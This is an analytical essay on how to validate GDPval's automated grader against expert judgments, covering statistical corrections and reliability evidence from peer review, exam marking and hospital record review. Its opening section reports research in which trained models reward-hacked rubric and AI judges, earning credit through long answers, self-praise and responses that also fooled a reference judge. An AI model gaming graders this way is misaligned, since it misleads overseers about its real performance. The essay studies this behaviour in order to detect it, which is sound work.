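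GDPval's automated grader uses rubrics, and a model trained against a rubric can earn credit it doesn't deserve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions and had three stronger AI judges check the grades. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned rubric credit that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

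But the strong grader didn't guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, and the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and few were for avoiding mistakes.

Models can also earn points by praising their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a mean rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when an AI judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward mere claims of correctness.

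Checking scores with a second AI judge may not reveal that a model has learned to exploit the first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against several judges and then scored them with a stronger reference judge. With simpler training judges, the reference scores eventually fell while the training scores rose, which exposed the problem. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the reference scores rose too, because the models had learned to write responses that the reference judge also overrated. One small model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of training judge had differed much less in their agreement with the reference judge than these training results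 would suggest.

These experiments show that agreement measured before training may not hold afterwards, but most used AI judges as the final reference, so they don't show how often experts would have been fooled. As a partial remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which narrowed the gap between the training judge and a stronger one. OpenAI has made GDPval's rubrics and automated grader public, so other developers could optimize against them, even by accident. A developer that has done so should have experts judge the resulting work before quoting a win rate.

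### Better ways to validate a grader

With one expert verdict per pair, researchers can't tell whether a disagreement is the expert's mistake or the grader's. With three, they can look separately at the pairs on which all three experts agree. If experts err independently 18% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right about 99% of the time, so nearly every disagreement with it is the grader's mistake. OpenAI already has three verdicts on each output and could publish the grader's accuracy on unanimous pairs without hiring anyone. Those pairs are probably easier, though, so that figure would overstate the grader's overall accuracy.

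OpenAI could also report how often the grader turns experts' wins into losses, and losses into wins, for each model and file type. A grader might grade memos accurately but overrate slide decks from one company's models, and an average would not show that.

Planted errors can reveal mistakes that experts and the grader share, because researchers know the right answer without relying on either. An automated grader could also judge hundreds of altered workbooks for much less money than experts could. Giving some of the same workbooks to experts would show whether they and the grader overlook the same errors. If each catches half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%, but adding the grader doesn't help if both catch the same half.

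#### Testing whether the grader could replace an expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human judges and 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one judge at a time and check whether that judge or the AI agrees better with the others. Because the AI is cheaper, it is allowed to do slightly worse than the judge. The AI passes if it significantly beats this adjusted standard for at least half of the judges.

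The test requires the same people to judge every item, which isn't practical across GDPval's 44 occupations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and measures how much the chance-corrected disagreement rises. By default, the AI passes if the data rule out a rise of more than 10%. In trials with 18 AI models and 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% with the best prompt for each.

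By a rough calculation, OpenAI's grader would narrowly fail. Three experts form three pairs, and each pair disagrees 29.2% of the time. Replacing one expert with the grader leaves one pair of experts and creates two expert-grader pairs, which each disagree 34.3% of the time. Average disagreement rises from 29.2% to 32.6%, a relative increase of 12%.

Passing would show only that the grader reproduces what the experts' judgments have in common, including their shared mistakes. In the earlier example, the grader that always chose the more polished deliverable would pass easily and score higher than the perfect grader.

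#### Correcting automated verdicts with a few expert ones

A benchmark doesn't have to choose between experts and an automated grader. With *prediction-powered inference*, the grader judges a large number of comparisons and experts judge a small random sample. The sample shows how far the grader's win rate is from the experts', and researchers subtract the difference:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

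Here $\hat{p}$ is the AI's win rate in the large set according to the grader, and $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the grader's and the expert's verdicts on the $j$th of the $m$ comparisons in the sample.

Suppose an automated grader gives a new model a 58% win rate over 2,000 comparisons. In a separate random sample of 200 comparisons, the model wins 120 (60%) according to the grader and 102 (51%) according to experts. The grader's win rate is 9 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 9 = 49%.

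The correction also has a margin of error, which depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree. The table assumes that verdicts are independent and that the grader and the experts disagree 34% of the time, as on GDPval.

| Method | Win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated verdicts alone | 58% | ±2 points |
| The 200 expert verdicts alone | 51% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 49% | ±8 points |
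| Weighted version (PPI++) | 50% | ±7 points |
| Correction for error rates (Rogan–Gladen) | 45% | ±21 points |

The automated verdicts alone look the most precise, but their interval excludes the experts' figure. The basic correction removes the bias but is less precise than using only the 200 expert verdicts.

PPI++ starts from the experts' win rate and adjusts it by only a fraction of the difference between the grader's win rates in the large set and the sample. The best fraction here is about 0.3, which reduces the margin from 6.9 points with experts alone to 6.6. Experts could get the same reduction by judging about 20 more comparisons, so the 2,000 automated verdicts are worth roughly $1,800 of expert grading.

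A better grader would save more expert verdicts. If it agreed with experts 82% of the time and the win rates stayed the same, the margin with PPI++ would be 5.4 points, equivalent to about 325 expert verdicts instead of 200. Lee and colleagues find that an automated grader with their correction can beat using experts alone, but only under some conditions, and that these conditions broaden as the grader gets more accurate.

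The Rogan–Gladen correction does so badly here because it divides by a measure of the grader's accuracy that is only about 0.3. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. Very small expert samples are still a problem, and the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-labeled items before it reports results.

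All these corrections estimate the win rate experts would give, so they can't remove the experts' own biases. Researchers also need experts to judge a sample from the model whose win rate they want to correct. To compare two new models, OpenAI would need expert judgments on a sample from each, at a cost of about $34,000 for 200 comparisons per model.

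## Evidence from peer review, essay marking and clinical record review

Every check on an automated grader eventually relies on human experts, but OpenAI has published little about how well GDPval's experts judge. Researchers have more thoroughly tested the similar judgments that conferences, exam boards and hospitals have relied on for decades.

### Two committees for the same papers

As program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. They revisit this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. A committee usually consisted of at least three reviewers and an area chair, who led their discussion and recommended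 a decision. In 2021, the committees didn't know that another committee was judging the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

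The NeurIPS committees disagreed roughly one-third less often than they would have if they had decided at random. That amounts to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.31 to 0.35, about the same as the 0.3 to 0.4 estimated earlier for GDPval's graders. But each NeurIPS decision drew on several people and a discussion, while a GDPval verdict comes from one person.

The 23.0% disagreement rate in the 2021 experiment treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%, though both committees would probably have rejected most of them. However, some authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may have made the two committees more likely to disagree.

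Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked for their view of the disagreement. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they said their own committee was right, and in 7% they said the other committee was. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered their flaws fatal.

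It may be possible to estimate disagreement between committees without the work of rerunning the review process. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees, and with three reviewers per committee, its estimate for 2021 matched the result of the experiment.

### Why clearly weak papers get more consistent decisions

A second committee would have reversed half of the acceptances and about 15% of the rejections. If both committees had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the second would have reversed 77% of the acceptances and 23% of the rejections. Both observed rates are about a third lower than these, so they don't show that reviewers recognize bad papers more easily than good ones.

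The chance that two committees agree on a paper depends on how far it is from the cutoff. Suppose paper quality follows a bell curve, each committee judges it with some random error, and each accepts the 22.7% of papers it rates highest. If the two committees' judgments have a correlation of 0.56, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts, as happened in 2021.

| True quality of the paper | Chance that a committee accepts it | Chance that two committees disagree |
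|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 13% | 23% |
| One standard deviation above average | 50% | 50% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 87% | 23% |

A committee would have to make a very large mistake to accept a clearly weak paper. It is also fairly unlikely to reject an outstanding one, but only about 2% of papers are two or more standard deviations above average. Most accepted papers are much closer to the cutoff, where a slightly stricter reviewer can change the decision.

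Choosing the best of the good papers is even harder. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. The bell-curve model predicts about six. The difference could be due to chance, or it could arise because the chairs also considered how many people a paper would interest, which is partly a matter of taste.

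A different cutoff can reverse the pattern. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially on acceptance but not on rejection. They recommended revision more often than rejection, so deciding whether to reject a paper may have been harder there than deciding whether to accept it. The study also treats other agreement statistics as more suitable than Cohen's kappa, for much the same reason as the study of reviews at *Nature* and its sister journals.

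Cortes and Lawrence found some evidence that reviewers were better at judging weak papers. Seven years after the conference, the correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.05 for accepted papers, but 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Citations also measure influence more than quality. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

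In GDPval, the human deliverable serves as the cutoff, so the cutoff differs from task to task. Graders should readily agree that an unreadable PDF from the AI is worse than a usable one. They should agree less often when the AI's audit workbook is about as good as the auditor's, as with reviewers judging a paper near the NeurIPS cutoff.

Conference reviewers and GDPval's graders both judge long documents mostly by reading them. But reviewers also have to judge how original and important a paper is, often without another paper on the same question to compare it with. GDPval's graders compare two attempts at a specific request, so they may find it easier to agree. The complexity of the work alone should not make their agreement much lower than the reviewers'.

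### Journal reviewers agree even less

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, and studies that reported Cohen's kappa averaged 0.17. These figures may be too high, because small studies tended to report better agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with poor agreement were less likely to be published.

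In the analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names agreed with each other no more than those who did. This is weak evidence about blinding, because only three of the 44 reliability figures came from reviews in which both authors and reviewers were anonymous. Bornmann and colleagues also note that reviewers can identify who wrote a quarter to a third of anonymous manuscripts.

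Low agreement between reviewers isn't always a defect. An editor who chooses a generalist and a specialist will get more disagreement than one who chooses two specialists, but may also learn more about the paper. Similarly, a statistician and a senior auditor comparing two audit workbooks could disagree about which is better because one noticed a sampling error and the other noticed a missing division.

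### Essay readers with different priorities

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 people to grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them use their own standards. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. A few eccentric readers among the 53 could produce that spread, so the median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is more informative.

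Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' tastes. Most of the rest was shared opinion about which papers were good. They also used factor analysis, which looks for readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together, and found five groups of readers, or "schools of thought", that differed systematically.

Suppose one group of readers cares most about ideas and another about correct grammar. The two groups will grade a paper with an original argument and many grammatical mistakes differently, however carefully they read it. Adding ten more readers from the first group would raise the paper's average grade and make that grade look more reliable.

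Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950) found similar but weaker groups among 20 readers of 38 essays, and warned that they could be due to chance. Diederich's later, larger study makes it less likely that chance explains all of the groups.

GDPval's graders may also fall into groups with different standards, even though OpenAI chose them from the relevant occupation. In Diederich's study, readers from each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Concierges could likewise be split between those who value complete instructions and those who want a manual that new staff will actually read. To find such groups, OpenAI would need many graders to judge the same deliverables, and three verdicts per output are too few.

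### How exam boards check their markers

Exam markers have more guidance than Diederich's readers did. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analyzed about 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams. Most of these marks were for *seeds*, answers that senior examiners had already marked and exam boards secretly mixed in with the rest.

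Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. If an examiner's mark is too far from the senior examiners' "definitive" mark, the board can offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking.

Rhead and colleagues used the differences to estimate how often students would get the grade that the definitive marks implied. The probability ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every subject the study covered, students had a better than 95% chance of getting that grade or one next to it.

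An essay can have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards recorded only one as definitive, so the 52% doesn't mean that almost half the English students received a grade they didn't deserve. The estimate also depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are, since a two-mark difference changes a student's grade only if it crosses a boundary.

Grades for whole qualifications were more consistent than grades for single papers, because a generous mark on one question can offset a harsh one on another. A GDPval win rate also combines many verdicts, but random errors cancel less completely because they pull the rate toward 50%.

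OpenAI could monitor graders during a test by mixing seeds, which are pairs that a panel has already studied and judged, into each grader's work. It could then look for graders whose verdicts differ from the panel's unusually often. Unlike planted errors, seeds could also cover matters such as tone and organization.

But seeds only measure how well graders agree with the panel, which may itself be wrong. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that a seed's definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners agree on a different one. They also warn that a board could make its markers look better by choosing easy answers as seeds.

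### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In *comparative judgment*, teachers or examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of student work, and a model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a ranking. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a summary of exam research in England, reports that ordinary marking, paired comparison and placing several answers in order produced very similar rankings of long answers.

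This looks quite different from JudgmentBench, where the lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order much better than their rubric scores did. JudgmentBench kept the differences between outputs modest by design. Real exam answers usually range from very weak to excellent, so several methods can rank them in nearly the same order.

Some systems pair essays during judging, matching those that have done about equally well so far. This *adaptive pairing* saves time because judges don't have to compare as many excellent essays with terrible ones. Its advocates have reported very high reliability, but critics argue that the method can inflate reliability estimates.

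Suppose judges compare four essays by tossing coins instead of reading them. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. The system then pairs the two winners and the two losers, and A beats C while B beats D. The results look consistent, with A at the top and D at the bottom. But these four tosses could not have produced a contradiction, because no first-round loser faces a first-round winner in the second round. If the judges had tossed a coin for all six possible pairs, they would have contradicted themselves 62.5% of the time, for example with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

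The usual reliability statistic for these rankings compares the spread of the essays' estimated strengths with the estimated error. Adaptive pairing can widen that spread by separating essays that won or lost by chance, so the statistic can overstate how reliably the rankings reflect real differences in quality. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges rank the same essays and see how well the rankings match.

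GDPval avoids this problem because it compares every AI deliverable with the human one. GDPval-AA increasingly pairs models with similar ratings, but such adaptive pairing causes less trouble when each competitor takes part in many comparisons and has first faced a wide range of opponents, as models on GDPval-AA do. A separate ranking from a second panel would still be useful.

Comparative judgment is quite similar to GDPval, since experts compare two responses to the same task. But experts compare each essay with many others, so one unusually good or bad essay among them has little effect on its score, while a GDPval result depends on just one professional's deliverable per task.

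### Automated essay scoring

Schools and testing companies used automated essay graders long before modern AI models existed. These programs graded essays on features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and could match human marks about as often as two human markers matched each other. Good writers tend to write more in the time available, so length helps to predict an essay's mark even if the program can't assess the argument.

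Scoring programs match human markers only when students write normally. Critics have obtained high scores with long essays full of impressive words and no coherent meaning. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, helped build a program that generated such essays. A human marker would notice the nonsense, but a scoring program trained on sincere essays might have had no examples of long, meaningless essays with low marks.

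Modern automated graders can follow an argument and open a spreadsheet, so the tricks that fooled older graders are less likely to work on them. But the training experiments described earlier showed that models can learn to exploit these graders in other ways. Exam boards could partly protect against this by also having a person read each essay. OpenAI can do the same for GDPval by continuing to use experts for its headline results.

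### Judging whether a death was preventable

Hospitals ask doctors to read the records of patients who died and decide whether better care would have saved them. Like experts judging a long report, these doctors rarely have an answer key and may have to find one important mistake among many pages. A review by Goldman, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, combined 21 findings from 13 studies of peer assessments of quality of care and found an average kappa of 0.31.

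Reviewers agree more on some questions than on others. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports good agreement on whether medical care had harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. *Profiling quality of care* reports that reviews were more reliable for conditions with strong evidence about the right treatment. Two auditors should likewise agree more readily on whether a percentage is wrong than on whether a better sample would have changed the audit's conclusion.

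Hayward and Hofer argued in 2001 that preventability was "in the eye of the reviewer". In their study, reviewers' ratings suggested that about 6% of deaths were preventable, before adjusting for how many of those patients would have lived another three months. A critic in an anesthesia safety foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) replied that this figure was close to the 8% in an earlier study, and suspected that some reviewers had wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that hospitals were safer than people believed.

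In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed 111 American deaths from Hayward and Hofer's data, along with 191 British ones. A single review had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.27. In both countries, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews. After the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between reviewers and inconsistency from one review to the next, less than 1% of deaths remained in that category.

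#### How rare events produce inflated counts

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and that a reviewer recognizes 70% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the other deaths. The reviewer would flag 7 preventable deaths and about 50 others, and so would report that 5.7% of deaths were preventable instead of 1%.

| How the hospital counts a death as preventable | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
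|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 7 | 50 | 5.7% |
| At least two of three reviewers flag it | 8 | 7 | 1.5% |
| At least one of three reviewers flags it | 10 | 141 | 15.1% |

The table assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Counting only the deaths that at least two of three reviewers flag removes most of the false alarms, but counting every death that any reviewer flags adds many more. Adding reviewers can therefore make a hospital's count less accurate if it combines their opinions badly.

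Even after a statistical correction for noise, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' figure of less than 1% describes only what an average reviewer would conclude, and that reviewer may miss some preventable deaths. The researchers argue against using such ratings to count preventable deaths and would rather have reviewers rate the quality of care.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) classified 3.6% of 3,400 deaths in England as avoidable. To reduce false positives, reviewers discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable, but not those that seemed unavoidable, so the check could lower the count more easily than raise it. OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5 was also one-sided, because experts reconsidered the model's losses but not its wins.

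Single reviews are especially unsuitable for deciding what happened in an individual case. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) gives this as one reason not to rank hospitals by avoidable deaths.

#### What this means for catastrophic AI errors

Wins and losses on GDPval are both common, so a win rate near 50% doesn't have this problem, but the rate of catastrophic errors does because they are rare. When OpenAI asked experts to reconsider GPT-5's losses, they called about 3% of them catastrophic. If experts recognized half of the real catastrophes and mistakenly gave that label to 2% of the losing deliverables that weren't catastrophic, the true rate would be about 2%, and two thirds of the deliverables they labeled catastrophic would be mislabeled.

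The total number of catastrophes would be roughly right because missed catastrophes offset most of the false alarms. But most of the files labeled catastrophic would be false alarms, so they would be a poor sample for studying what makes AI work dangerous. A second and third expert should therefore check each suspected catastrophe and a random sample of the other deliverables.

Hospital reviews also differ from GDPval in ways that probably make them less reliable. Reviewers know the patient died, which can make ordinary care look worse in hindsight. They have to imagine how the patient would have fared with different treatment, and they may hesitate to criticize a colleague. A GDPval grader can compare two finished deliverables and usually doesn't have to guess what would have happened to the client.

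### What more graders add

The simplest remedy for unreliable verdicts is to average more of them. Suppose each grader's score is the work's true quality plus an independent error. If the variance of quality is $T$ and the variance of the errors is $E$, one grader's reliability is

$$r = \frac{T}{T + E}$$

When $k$ graders score the same work, the average still contains all of the variation in quality, but the variance of its error falls to $E/k$. Substituting that into the formula gives

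$$r_k = \frac{T}{T + E/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, used earlier for the audiologists' ratings. With a reliability of 0.25 for one grader, about what Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found, three graders have a reliability of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.25}{1 + 2 \times 0.25} = 0.50$$

and six have a reliability of 1.5/2.25, or 0.67. The first two extra graders raise reliability by 0.25, and the next three raise it by only 0.17.

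The table applies the formula to the other fields. For grant applications, it uses a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.2. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives that figure for several studies, but also describes one with a figure of 0.80. Hogan's and GDPval's figures are chance-corrected agreement, which is close enough to reliability for a rough calculation.

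| Work being judged | One grader | Three graders | Six graders | Graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applications | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Hospital deaths (Manaseki-Holland and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Student papers (Diederich and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 8 |
| Hospital deaths (Hogan and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 5 |
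| GDPval deliverables | 0.3–0.4 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.72–0.80 | 6–10 |

These numbers apply to the average verdict on one piece of work. A benchmark or hospital system that wants only an overall rate can also average over many tasks or deaths, so it needs fewer graders for each. It must still account for biases and the distortion that random errors cause.

#### When graders influence each other

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent, which may not have been true of the 2014 NeurIPS reviews. Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into three parts: the paper's quality, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the paper's quality and the reviewer's opinion of it accounted for almost equal shares of the remaining variation in scores, so a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.50.

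They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each committee averaged at least three reviewers, so the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75. By the same formula, the observed 0.55 implies a reliability of only 0.29 for one reviewer, close to Bornmann's figure for journals.

One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. If a confident reviewer persuades two others, their three scores look like independent judgments of the paper's quality, but a different committee might not agree.

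The decisions show a similar gap. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, but the real second committee accepted about half. They attribute the difference partly to the small sample. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers and also found that the second committee accepted about half, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

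### Which remedies work

#### Training

Training alone hasn't produced high agreement. Hogan and colleagues gave experienced doctors a day of training, written guidance, a structured form and advice from experts, and the doctors reached a kappa of 0.45. The British reviewers in Manaseki-Holland's study had a day and a half of training and practiced at home, but a single review had a reliability of 0.27. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so the training may still have helped. Trials that had one found little benefit for peer reviewers, as described earlier.

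Continuous monitoring is probably more useful than a single training session because it can catch graders whose standards drift. Even so, Rhead and colleagues found that marking consistency in England neither improved nor declined between 2013 and 2017.

#### Explicit criteria

Explicit criteria improve agreement most when they turn a broad judgment into a factual check, and much less when they only divide it into several smaller judgments. Factual checks are one reason mathematics marking is so consistent, and they also explain the near-perfect agreement on MKA's rubrics.

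*Structured peer review* describes a trial at 23 journals in which reviewers answered specific questions about 107 manuscripts. Reviewers agreed at least partly 72% of the time on a manuscript's structure and flow, 53% on whether the results supported the conclusions, and 52% on the statistics. Specific questions can make reviewers consider the statistics without giving them the knowledge to assess them.

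Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the committee then decide how much each score counts. This would stop each reviewer from weighting the criteria by their own priorities. For GDPval, OpenAI could ask the client what mattered in the original job, such as accurate totals or a presentation ready for the board, and share the answer with both the AI and the graders.

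#### Discussion

Discussion often makes raters agree with each other without making their ratings more repeatable. In a study of 95 hospital records, 13 doctors first rated each case alone and then discussed it in pairs. For ratings of whether medical care had caused a patient's abnormal test result, reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between doctors from different pairs. For ratings of overall quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs.

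Each pair had largely settled on its own answer, so a hospital that measured agreement only within pairs would have thought that discussion worked extremely well. Discussion made little difference at NeurIPS in 2021 either, where the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterwards.

Discussion can still help when one grader notices something another can verify, such as a missing tab in a workbook. Graders could exchange factual findings and then give their final verdicts separately. To test whether this helped, OpenAI would have to compare the verdicts of groups that had never spoken to each other.

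#### More graders, or the same graders throughout

Extra graders reliably reduce independent errors, but at GDPval's average cost of $86 per comparison, using six graders per output instead of three would add about $170,000 per model. The extra graders would make the average verdict on each deliverable more repeatable, but spending the money on new tasks would do more to make the overall win rate precise.

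Another approach is to have fewer, better-qualified people each judge more of the work. Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant review trial in which a few expert readers each assessed every proposal in their specialty for a small payment. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the applicants reached a reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.63 for one reader. It would take about 29 ordinary reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.2, to reach 0.88.

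The trial changed both the readers' expertise and the number of proposals they saw, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A reader who has seen every proposal can compare them with each other, while an ordinary reviewer may see only one or two. Also, these ratings were of the applicants, and a track record may be easier to judge than a plan for future research.

OpenAI could try this by having the same few graders judge every model on all five public tasks in an occupation. They would know the tasks well and apply the same standards to each model. But they would also have more chances to learn each model's style, which would weaken the blinding, and any preference they shared would affect every result in that occupation. A trial in two or three occupations could compare this panel with a second fixed panel and with graders who each see only one task.
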